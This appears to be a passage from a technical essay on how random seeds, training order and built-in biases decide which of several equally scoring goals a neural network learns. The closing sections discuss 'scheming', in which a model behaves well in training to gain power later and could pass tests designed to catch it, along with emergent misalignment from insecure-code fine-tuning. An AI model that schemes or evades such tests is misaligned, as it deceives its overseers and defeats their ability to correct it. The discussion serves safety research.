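Suppose the column has buckled to the left, so its state is −√r, and we want it on the right. A steady push h to the right works against the restoring force rx − x³, which resists most strongly at x = −√(r/3), where its size is 2(r/3)^(3/2). A weaker push only shifts the state a little, while a stronger one removes the left branch. This is the fold of the imperfect pitchfork again, but with r fixed and h varying. We could instead give the column a single shove, which must carry it more than √r, past the border at zero.

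| r | Steady push that removes the branch | Single shove that crosses the border |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1 |

From the first row to the last, the steady push needed to reverse the choice grows a thousandfold, while the shove needed grows only tenfold. Noise loses its effect fastest. At a noise intensity of 0.01, a standard estimate of the average wait for a random crossing is about 33,000 time units at r = 0.4 and more than 10²² at r = 1.

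Once a push has moved the state past zero, removing the push doesn't return the state to its old branch. At r = 1, a push of 0.3 to the right moves the state from −1 to about −0.79, and it returns to −1 when the push ends. A push of 0.4 removes the left branch, and the state takes about 17 units of time to reach zero. If the push ends before then, the state returns to −1. After that, the state is in the other basin, so it settles at +1 even though the left branch reappears when the push ends. Moving it back would take a push of more than 0.38 to the left.

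This dependence on past pushes is *hysteresis*. Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov (2007) note in *Cusp bifurcation* that it occurs wherever three equilibria can merge and vanish in pairs as two parameters vary, as they can near r = 0 and h = 0. Magnetic memory uses hysteresis, according to Galileo Unbound's *Biased Double-well Potential*.

An easier way to change branches is to take the load off the column, straighten it and load it again with a small push to the right. The equivalent in training is to return to a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights, from before the choice became fixed.

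In ordinary training, where r stays fixed, the push needed to reverse the choice grows as the weights move away from the border. Near the centre, it grows as e^(rt). At r = 1, an offset of 0.001 grows to 0.1 in 4.6 units of time, so reversing the choice then takes a push 100 times larger.

### Two tables with the same training entries

One set of experiments measured when the outcome of training stops being easy to change, using networks that learn the multiplication table of a group. A *group* is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set, where every element can be undone. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses a standard example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The multiplication table lists the result for each of the 120 × 120 = 14,400 ordered pairs. Researchers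 usually train a network on a random 40% of the entries and test it on the rest. Such networks often memorise the training entries first and learn the rule much later, a delay known as *grokking*.

The experimenters replaced the random sample with one that two different tables fit equally well. Of the 120 rearrangements, 60 are *even*, meaning an even number of swaps produces them. Each of the others is an even rearrangement combined with a swap of objects 1 and 2. We can therefore label every element with an even rearrangement and a mark for whether the extra swap is present.

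The second group uses the same 120 labels, and two marks cancel in both groups. The tables differ only when the first element of a pair has a mark. In the first table, the extra swap then exchanges the roles of objects 1 and 2 in the second element's rearrangement, while in the second table the mark leaves that rearrangement unchanged.

The tables therefore agree on all 7,200 entries whose first element has no mark, and on 720 others where exchanging objects 1 and 2 makes no difference. Together, these 7,920 entries make up 55% of the table. The tables differ on the remaining 6,480 entries.

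The experimenters trained small networks with one hidden layer on all the shared entries and none of the conflicting ones. Within each experiment, the runs differed only in their initial weights.

| Groups | Runs | Learned the first table | Learned the second table | Learned neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrangements of five objects, and their tagged counterpart | 100 | about 4% | about 6% | about 90% |
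| Rearrangements of four objects, and their tagged counterpart | 10,000 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 93% |

The top row gives no evidence of a bias. If each of ten successful networks chose by a fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 6 would occur about 75% of the time, and the experimenters do not claim a preference. The bottom row shows a strong bias, with roughly 650 networks against 50.

The experimenters suspected that networks prefer the simpler table. In the experiment with four objects, the networks that learned the favoured table tended to have smaller weights, a lower score on a measure of complexity, and a lower training loss at the end. The difference in loss means the two outcomes weren't exactly tied on the objective. With another pair of groups, each with 96 elements, the networks only ever learned the one in which the order of combination doesn't matter. But the experimenters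 found no measure of a group's simplicity that always predicted the preference, and they say the 96-element result may be a coincidence.

The networks that learned neither table don't fit the pitchfork comparison well, because a pitchfork has only two possible outcomes. These networks got every shared entry right, but their answers elsewhere were diverse and generally weren't simple combinations of the two tables. They hadn't necessarily memorized the shared entries, because networks trained on a random 60% of those entries always got the other 40% right.

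### Settled before it shows

The experimenters computed each training step from the whole training set, so nothing random happened after the initial weights were drawn. Those weights literally determined the outcome, just as the starting offset determines which way an undisturbed column buckles. The more informative question is when the outcome becomes robust to disturbance.

To find out when the choice becomes fixed, the researchers saved copies of the network's weights at regular intervals during training, added small random numbers to each copy, and resumed training. The outcome became robust to these changes only after some training, but well before the network's answers on the conflicting entries showed which table it would learn. The researchers compare this to an embryonic cell whose fate is already set while it still looks like its neighbours.

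The choice in the three-layer thermometer network also became hard to reverse while its loss was still on the plateau. In the group experiments, however, robustness did not increase steadily. After about 600 passes through the training data, one network moved toward the second table and became more sensitive to disturbance, before finally learning the first. By contrast, a noiseless state in a one-variable pitchfork never turns back toward the border.

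A further experiment tested whether networks keep a rule once they have learned it. The experimenters trained networks on random samples of the first table, which reliably taught them the table, and then continued training on only the shared entries, which are all consistent with it. Even so, 7% of the networks partly lost the table while still getting every shared entry right. With the second table, 8% did. A few later recovered completely, but the experimenters examined these rare cases only briefly and don't claim that they are typical.

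In contrast, networks that had learned one of the four-object tables from the shared entries kept it. So two networks can give the same answers to every question but differ in how stable the learned rule is. The transplanted networks' weights came from a different training set, so the loss on the shared entries may not have a deep basin around them.

### When copies stop diverging

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the usual test for larger networks in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations of the images. Then they mixed the two finished sets of weights in varying proportions. If every mixture classifies images about as well as the two networks, they lie in one connected region of low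 loss. If the error rises by 2 percentage points or more somewhere between them, a *barrier* separates them.

When they copied the networks at the very start, only the smallest kind passed this test. For the others, the worst mixtures did no better than guessing. Copies made later did pass:

| Network | Share of training after which copies ended in one region |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | 3% |
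| Inception-v3 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% |

Copies made later also have less time left to drift apart, which might have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues ruled this out for the two smaller networks in the table by giving every pair of copies a full-length training run, which hardly changed the results.

The test has a weakness, because a barrier can also separate two networks that compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) checked for this. They trained two copies of a network on the same examples in the same order, and changed one copy's weights slightly, once. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier at the end. The same changes made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect, and halfway through training only very large ones, about 10% of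 the initial weights, produced any barrier. Reordering the hidden units did not lower the barriers, and the networks' internal activations also differed. They conclude that the copies had learned different functions, although a better method of matching units might change that conclusion.

Networks on either side of a barrier can still follow the same broad rule, because the networks in each pair performed about equally well and no one gave them conflicting cases like those in the multiplication tables. The percentages therefore show when a network becomes committed to a region of weights, which could be before or after it becomes committed to a rule.

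### A temporary deficit with lasting effects

One can also temporarily disturb the data instead of the weights. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, found that interference early in training can permanently impair a network's ability to combine two sources of information. The effect appeared in deep linear networks but not in shallow ones. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) links it to competition between the sources.

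The thermometer example shows how this can happen. Suppose the two readings now have independent errors, each with a tenth of the temperature's variance, so the best network averages the readings. We cover the right thermometer until the network has learned to rely on the left, then uncover it. In a one-layer network, the imbalance fades over about 10 units of time. In a three-layer network, the right chain's weights are still near 0.001. The left reading has already removed most of the error that would make them grow, so they take about 11,000 units to catch up. With a small penalty on the weights, they may never grow.

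*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) points out that the critical periods in linear networks come from defects artificially introduced into one half of the network, so they are limited evidence about ordinary training. This limitation matters less for steering, because someone who withholds or adds data early on is deliberately creating such a difference.

Training history can also persist in a network's internal representations without showing in its behaviour. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports 20 paired experiments in which two networks trained first on different classes and then on the same data. Most pairs came to behave alike, but their internal representations differed even after 50,000 further updates on the shared data. The paper does not claim to prove hysteresis in general.

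### Whether fine-tuning reopens the choice

If a choice becomes fixed early in pretraining, later training may be unable to reverse it. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The models learned seven kinds of geometric statement about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without seeing a map. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, all four cities were in the Americas or all were elsewhere. The test examples mixed the two groups.

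The final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Varying the data order across 14 fine-tuning runs for each of seven models made much less difference than varying the pretraining seed. Only models near the borderline between success and failure were sensitive to the fine-tuning seed.

In a second experiment, Yang and Park pretrained models on data that never related an American city to one elsewhere, then fine-tuned them on the missing relations. Test accuracy stayed at about 11%, and none of the 25 runs got above the level the researchers treat as failure. Accuracy rose well above chance when they pulled the model's internal activations toward those of a model that had seen mixed data from the start. The same treatment lifted two ordinary models with poor seeds to about 28%, whereas training them to imitate a good model's outputs left them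 at about 7%. The experiment shows that data that works when supplied early can fail when supplied late, though the seeds here produce better and worse models rather than equivalent goals.

Fine-tuning also involves its own choices, and longer pretraining doesn't always leave fewer of them open. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, small disturbances produced the largest barriers in the model pretrained longest. They saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on maths problems.

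*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) looked for hysteresis in *direct preference optimization*, which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. A setting called β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. One group of runs trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01, and ended with a lower logic score (−0.12 against 0.29). The lower score could be an after-effect of the higher β or a result of the 200 extra steps, and the experiment used only five seeds.

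### Rules that come and go

The strongest evidence against a single early commitment comes from large language models. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of two families of models on questions where a shallow pattern and the real task give different answers. In one test, the model sees sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the pattern. The 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens (word fragments) of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on standard tests were stable throughout.

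The researchers call this *mode-hopping*. One more training step hardly changed the model's answers, so each state was locally stable. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the hopping but did not stop it. The researchers suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of pretraining determine which prevails. In the pitchfork model, h would keep changing sign, and r would be small enough for the state to follow it. Larger models hopped less on easy tasks but still hopped on harder ones.

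The hopping also affected fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. When Wen and colleagues did this to different checkpoints, some became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer. The starting checkpoint can therefore matter as much as the fine-tuning data for how the model generalises.

They could also steer the hopping. They continued pretraining from one checkpoint on data chosen because it had favoured either the shallow pattern or the general solution in the original run. Each selection kept the model using the one it favoured, while randomly chosen data let the model hop between the two. They call this a small preliminary experiment, and it used only the test with successive answers.

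### Steering early, and the limits of the analogy

Both the theory and most of the experiments favour intervening early. In the group experiments, by the time the conflicting entries showed which table a network had learned, it was too late for a small correction. The end of training is therefore a poor time to discover that a model has the wrong goal, unless earlier checkpoints are available. The tests by Frankle and Kwok and their colleagues can be used to find the right checkpoint by asking a question that separates the two goals instead of measuring the barrier.

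A random disturbance, however, only selects a branch at random again. Steering the choice requires a push that always favours the same branch. The natural source is training data on which the goals differ, such as the few levels in which Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. If such data are available, there is less reason to use them sparingly, since a steady push that is too weak has no lasting effect once the branches are far apart. According to the mode-hopping results, later data can also undo an early push, so the push may have to continue.

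The normal form does not give a reliable estimate of how large the push must be. Its thousandfold rise in the push required assumes one variable, a known distance from the bifurcation and a landscape that changes only through r. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between their disturbed and undisturbed networks did not grow exponentially over training, whereas it would near the centre of a pitchfork.

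The largest difference between the pitchfork model and a neural network is the number of directions in which the state can move. On a line, a state must cross the hump between two wells to pass from one to the other. Networks have thousands to billions of weights, and Frankle and colleagues expected curved paths of low error to join all the networks they studied, even those with a barrier on the straight line between them. If such a path joins two networks with different goals, a small push in the right direction could reverse the choice even late in training, though a random push would be very unlikely to point that way.

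## Why do researchers disagree about how much chance matters?

A trained system can end up with one goal and not another for three reasons. The objective may score that goal higher, the architecture or training method may favor it in every run, or the random choices in that particular run may have happened to produce it. Researchers mostly accept that all three happen, but they disagree about which of the last two usually decides the goal when the objective scores several goals equally.

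In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) define *inductive biases* as the factors other than the data that influence the solutions a network finds. The starting weights are one such factor. Their typical size is the same in every run, so it biases every run in the same way, while their individual values change with the seed.

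The objective determines which goal a model learns whenever training includes cases in which the goals earn different scores. Designers can add such cases, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in 2% of levels. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considers the extreme case, in which training is so varied that a model can score well only if it fully understands what its designers want. Even then, he argues, the objective doesn't determine the goal, because a model that wants what its designers want scores the same as one that wants something else and behaves well only so that training will not change it.

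### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 post by Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger, defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. It describes two extremes, which differ in how one would predict a trained system's goal:

| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with different seeds | End with different internal mechanisms and different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | End with essentially the same solution |
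| A check halfway through training | Predicts the final goal well | May mislead, because late changes replace early mechanisms |
| Another laboratory's similar run | Predicts the goal poorly | Predicts it well |
| An early intervention | Can have a large, lasting effect | Later training tends to undo it |
| Working out the goal in advance | Requires following what the model learns, and in what order | Requires only a rule for comparing finished solutions, such as which is simplest |

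Several mechanisms could cause high path dependence. For example, a feature learned early can remove the error that would have made another feature grow, as the left thermometer did when the right one was covered. Low path dependence could arise if a later, more efficient mechanism removed the earlier ones, or if so many low-loss paths connected the solutions that training could always reach the best one.

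Hebbar and Hubinger don't say which extreme is closer to the truth, but in his talk Hubinger leans slightly toward low path dependence. As evidence for high path dependence, he cites the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT and reinforcement learning experiments where the same set-up sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The reinforcement learning runs are weak evidence about equivalent goals, because a run that fails to learn has a worse score. The copies of BERT are better evidence, since their ordinary scores were nearly equal.

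His main evidence for low path dependence is grokking, in which a network eventually finds the exact rule whatever it did before. But in the usual experiments, the training examples point to a single simple rule. When the group experiments left two rules open, networks of the same kind reached different answers, some more often than others. Grokking therefore shows that training can recover from a bad start when there is one best answer, but chance could still determine which of two possible rules a network learns.

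The post separates two kinds of consistency, which are how well the middle of a run predicts its end and how well one run predicts another. It leaves open whether a system with more of one has less of the other. The group networks fit that pattern, because their outcomes differed between seeds but became robust well before the end of a run. The language models that hopped between shallow and general answers did not fit it. Their answers at one checkpoint poorly predicted those at the next, but this alone does not make a second run any more predictable.

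Readers of the post also argued that path dependence probably varies between training processes, so designers may be able to choose how path-dependent training is. They added that two runs that behave differently are enough to show path dependence, whereas ruling it out requires showing that the runs agree on practically every input.

### The pull of the simplest feature

The best evidence for systematic leanings comes from work on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple functions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defined simplicity by how many thresholds are needed to separate the classes. Each input in its classification data had 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to identify the class. The first number needed only one threshold, while each of the other 49 needed four because the classes alternated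 across five bands.

To find out which numbers a trained network used, the researchers replaced some of them with values from other, randomly chosen examples. The network could no longer tell the classes apart when they replaced the first number, but its outputs hardly changed when they replaced all the others. Similarly, when images joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, the networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

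The preference persisted even when it lowered accuracy. In another version, the first number was uninformative in 10% of examples, so a classifier using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy. Networks still relied on it, although the other numbers allowed 100%. Combining several trained networks did not reliably help either. If different seeds had led to different features, the combination should have used more of them, so the result suggests that the seeds led to the same feature.

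Networks of different designs can also learn in a similar order. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited images so that the average and spread of their pixel values matched those of another category, as described in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. Early in training, several kinds of network assigned the edited images to that other category. Later they became sensitive to finer structure.

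Simplicity bias is a strong argument against chance when one option is clearly simpler. It doesn't explain the choice when the options are equally simple, as in another of Shah and colleagues' datasets, where every number has five bands. It can also be hard to predict which option is simpler for a given network, as the bracket task showed.

### When more data changes the simplest answer

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, express the balance between simplicity and accuracy as a single cost. Imagine having to send someone the correct labels for N examples, using as few bits as possible. You first send a model, then the corrections that the model's predictions require. Apart from an amount that is the same for every model, the total is

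model cost + N × (extra bits per example)

The theory says that a network learns the model with the lowest total. Suppose that a classifier of birds can use the background, the bird's shape, or the shape plus detailed clues about where each photograph was taken:

| Model | Model cost (bits) | Extra bits per example | Total, N = 1,000 | Total, N = 10,000 | Total, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
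| Background | 100 | 0.2 | **300** | 2,100 | 20,100 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | **1,500** | 6,000 |
| Shape and location clues | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | **5,000** |

The theory predicts that, with more data, a network switches from an unreliable shortcut to the bird itself, and then to clues that may fail in a new place. Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and report that the networks switched features in the predicted order.

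In this account the seed doesn't matter, except perhaps near a crossover, where two models tie. With the numbers above, the background and the shape tie at 6,000 examples. Networks trained on about that many could differ from seed to seed, much as Qin and colleagues' language models behaved inconsistently at intermediate levels of data diversity.

### An optimiser can reverse the preference

A leaning can also come from the *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, an optimiser that developers have recently adopted for its speed. Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that its non-zero singular values are all approximately 1, which makes strong and weak modes grow at the same speed. In a simplified version of Muon, the time a mode takes to finish growing is proportional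 to the square root of its strength, so modes of strength 3, 2 and 1 finish after about 1.7, 1.4 and 1 units of time. The weakest mode finishes first, whereas under gradient descent the strongest does.

To see whether this changes what a network relies on, the researchers added one pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a position that indicated the correct digit. They then tested networks on images in which the pixel indicated the wrong digit. Networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent mostly relied on the handwriting, while those trained with Muon mostly relied on the pixel. But gradient descent was better at ignoring the pixel only when it was faint, and Muon was better when it was bright.

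In another experiment, a network had to translate between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, and saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. When trained with gradient descent, it also got the other 35 right, but with the simplified Muon it memorised the 14 pairings and failed on the rest. Both networks had converged, so the training loss could not be used to tell them apart.

So researchers who compare seeds under one optimiser may find that all the seeds agree, even though another optimiser would give a different answer. In terms of the imperfect pitchfork, changing the optimiser can change the sign of h.

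### Does training just sample from the weights?

Chris Mingard and colleagues proposed a more general explanation of such leanings. If one repeatedly draws random starting weights, without training, and keeps only the draws that fit the training data, some functions turn up more often than others because more settings of the weights produce them. In a comparison that Hubinger describes in his talk, Mingard and colleagues found that these frequencies were similar to how often gradient descent finds each function. If this holds generally, the route that training takes hardly matters, and one could predict the odds of a goal from the share of weight space that produces it.

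The thermometer networks are small enough to test the claim by calculation. In the table below, the starting weights are again the absolute values of normal random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.001. Almost none of these small draws would fit the data, but the odds among the ones that would fit can be calculated exactly.

| Network and outcome | Gradient flow | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, equal scales: response beyond ±0.9 | 29% | 29% |
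| Three layers, equal scales: response beyond ±0.9 | 99.9% | practically 100% |
| Two layers, left scale 1.5 times larger: left reading contributes more | 98% | practically 100% |
| Three layers, left scale 1.5 times larger: left reading contributes more | 63% | practically 100% |

Sampling reproduces the first three rows well but fails on the last, where it strongly favours the left thermometer because that one can fit the data with smaller weights. Under gradient flow in three layers, the outcome depends on which chain gets ahead near the start, not on how the finished solutions compare. A theory can therefore predict outcomes accurately on many tasks and still badly underestimate the role of chance on others.

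Under the sampling view, two models are also rarely equally likely. If the odds between them matched their total description lengths, each bit of difference would double the odds. In the bird example, each extra training example shifts the balance by 0.15 bits, so 22 examples more or fewer than the break-even 6,000 would make one model ten times as likely as the other. By contrast, in the one-unit network, even if one direction were 10% stronger, the other would still lead at escape in 30% of runs.

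### Ties that parameter symmetry breaks

*Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues, 2026) shows that a parameter symmetry can affect which function a network learns, even though it leaves the function itself unchanged. The paper models training as gradient flow with constant random noise of strength T, known as *Langevin dynamics*. Given enough time, the probability of finding the weights at any point becomes proportional to e^(−L/T), where L is the loss. If two functions have the same loss, the one that more settings of the weights can produce is more probable, an advantage called *entropy*.

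The difficulty is that there are often infinitely many settings. In a network that computes uvx, one can keep doubling u and halving v without changing the function. Portilheiro and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large weights, divide out the factor that grows without limit as the penalty shrinks, and compare what remains. They call the logarithm of the remainder the *renormalized entropy*.

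For the network uvx, and for diagonal linear networks in general, what remains is the same for every function, so the symmetry has no effect. For a linear network that multiplies two full square matrices, it is not. With two inputs and two outputs, their formula becomes the average of

1/√(s₁² cos²θ + s₂² sin²θ)

over all angles θ, where s₁ and s₂ are the singular values of the learned matrix. If both are 1, the average is 1. If s₂ falls to 0.1, it rises to 2.4, and at 0.01 it is 3.8. So if two functions fit equally well, the noise favours the one that is closer to having a single mode. The advantage is modest. A loss only about 1.3T higher is enough to cancel a factor of 3.8.

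This entropy breaks ties in the same direction in every run, so it is a systematic bias. It can't distinguish exact mirror images, because it depends only on the singular values, which don't change when the inputs and outputs are rotated together. A function that passes on only the first input therefore has the same entropy as one that passes on only the second.

In 2,048 simulated runs with four equally strong modes in the target, the smallest singular values were closer to this prediction than to one without the entropy term. But Langevin noise is equally strong in all directions, unlike the noise from randomly chosen examples. Training may also stop long before the prediction applies. The proof that noisy training without a penalty approaches the predicted distribution covers only diagonal networks. Its guaranteed error shrinks like 1/√(log t), so halving the error means raising the training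 time t to the fourth power. For ReLU networks with certain losses, the same theory predicts that the outputs eventually fade to zero, a state the researchers call "heat death" and one that useful ReLU networks have clearly not reached.

### How many goals would fit?

A contested argument about hidden goals is based on how many of them there are. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether an advanced model might perform well in training to gain power later, which he calls *scheming*. He argues that if scheming is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would lead a model to do it, while the goals that produce good performance without scheming are much more specific. Training might therefore select a schemer simply because so many different goals lead to scheming.

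Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, schemers are more numerous and so more likely. In the weaker "hazy" version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something in training works against it. He estimates about a 25% chance that a model will be a schemer if developers train it by standard methods and it is goal-directed, aware of its own situation and somewhat better than human level.

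In their reply, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply the same reasoning to a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions, and the network could give any of 19,999 answers to each one it has not seen. Almost every function that fits the 992 examples is therefore wrong nearly everywhere else, so by this reasoning the network should fail on new sums. In practice, networks generalise, even though bad solutions are within reach. By rewarding networks for failing on held-out data, other researchers have found some that fit their training data but do no better than guessing on new data, and these often lie close to the good ones in weight space.

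Belrose and Pope conclude that it is a mistake to assume every possibility is equally likely, and they put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Several commenters replied that one should count settings of the weights, not functions. If a model is a string of 20 bits, a function that needs 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 32,768 strings produce it, while a function that needs 15 leaves 5 free, so only 32 do. Counted this way, simple functions dominate and networks should generalise, so the addition example no longer refutes counting. But the argument then depends on how much of the weight space schemers occupy, not just on how many there are, and nobody has measured how much they occupy.

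The probability of an outcome can depend on what you count. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random from the whole disc. A commenter objects that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of counting. The author replies that nearly all possible genomes for a creature as clever as a mouse would also lack legs, yet evolution produced legs easily.

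Each step of the counting argument is open to a separate test.

Carlsmith himself doubts that the goals score the same. A schemer has to reason about why it should behave well and look for chances to stop, and that effort could lower its score. Before a model understands that it is in training, schemer-like goals also reduce its reward whenever they lead it away from the task.

Symmetry guarantees that two goals are equally likely only when swapping them leaves the whole training set-up unchanged, as it does for the two thermometers with equal scales but not for the two multiplication tables. Goals as different as honesty and a wish for power are even less likely to meet that condition. The odds of getting one kind of goal depend on how many such goals there are and how likely training is to produce each one. If there were 1,000 schemer goals for every other goal, but training were 10,000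 times less likely to produce each one, the odds would still be 10 to 1 against a schemer.

Success on new sums only partly shows that goals are safe. Addition has one right answer on held-out questions, which resemble the training examples. The agents that went for the yellow gem also generalised well in the ordinary sense, since they could find their way through new mazes. Belrose and Pope's example undermines the strict version more than the hazy one.

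Belrose and Pope also argue that goals are a way of describing patterns of behaviour, which the training data shape directly, rather than a separate component that training fills with arbitrary content. On this view, goals are easier to predict wherever the data give clear guidance, but Belrose and Pope concede that it's an open question which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

If a model became a schemer, chance could play an unusually large part in determining its goal, even if the scheming itself were predictable. Hubinger expects the goal to "crystallise", because any long-term goal would produce the same good behaviour and so training would not push the goal to change. Carlsmith notes that, with nothing holding it in place, the goal might instead drift under other pressures, such as weight decay. A drifting goal would be more like a point on the circle of equivalent solutions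 in a linear network than a branch of a pitchfork.

### What one would have to measure

Chance can decide between two goals even when they aren't exact mirror images. By the near-tie rule, it does so when the accumulated bias toward one goal is small compared with the random displacement. This answers another objection, that real goals are never exactly equivalent and so something other than chance must always favour one of them. Applying the rule to a large model means measuring the ratio of bias to displacement.

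The difference in score is hard to measure directly. Distinguishing an agent that succeeds in 90.1% of episodes from one that succeeds in 90.0% takes about 1.4 million episodes with each, if the episodes are independent. The score also reflects only the bias from the objective, not the bias from the architecture and the optimiser.

Repeating training with different seeds captures the combined effect of all the sources of chance, provided that researchers have a test on which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. The number of runs limits what they can conclude. If five runs all end with the same goal, another goal could still turn up in as many as 45% of runs, at 95% confidence. If ten runs all agree, the limit is 26%. Readers of Hebbar and Hubinger's post pointed to one public resource that has five training runs for each of two sizes of the language model GPT-2, with 600 saved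 checkpoints per run.

Researchers could measure the natural bias by deliberately pushing against it. Suppose 84% of runs end with goal A, which in the pitchfork formulas means that the accumulated bias equals the typical random displacement. The researchers then add training examples that favour goal B, and the split becomes even when these make up 1% of the data. The natural bias toward A is therefore as strong as the push from that 1%. If the effect is proportional, raising the share to 2% should leave A with only 16% of runs, which the researchers can check. A bias this small is easy to overcome, but if cancelling it took 30% of the data, it would be part of the system's design.

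Few laboratories could afford dozens of full training runs of a large model. They could instead measure the ratio in small models and see how it changes with size, or train copies of a large model to completion from several checkpoints, as Frankle and colleagues did with image classifiers. Copies trained from the same checkpoint would differ only in what was still undecided at that point, so this method would underestimate the effect of the starting weights.

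All these measurements depend on a test that separates the goals. Such a test may not exist for the goals that worry Carlsmith, because a schemer that recognised it would behave like a model that was not scheming. Researchers would then need evidence from inside the network, such as the attention heads that helped to predict which transformers would check nesting. Li and colleagues could confirm what those heads indicated because they could also see how the networks answered the deciding questions.
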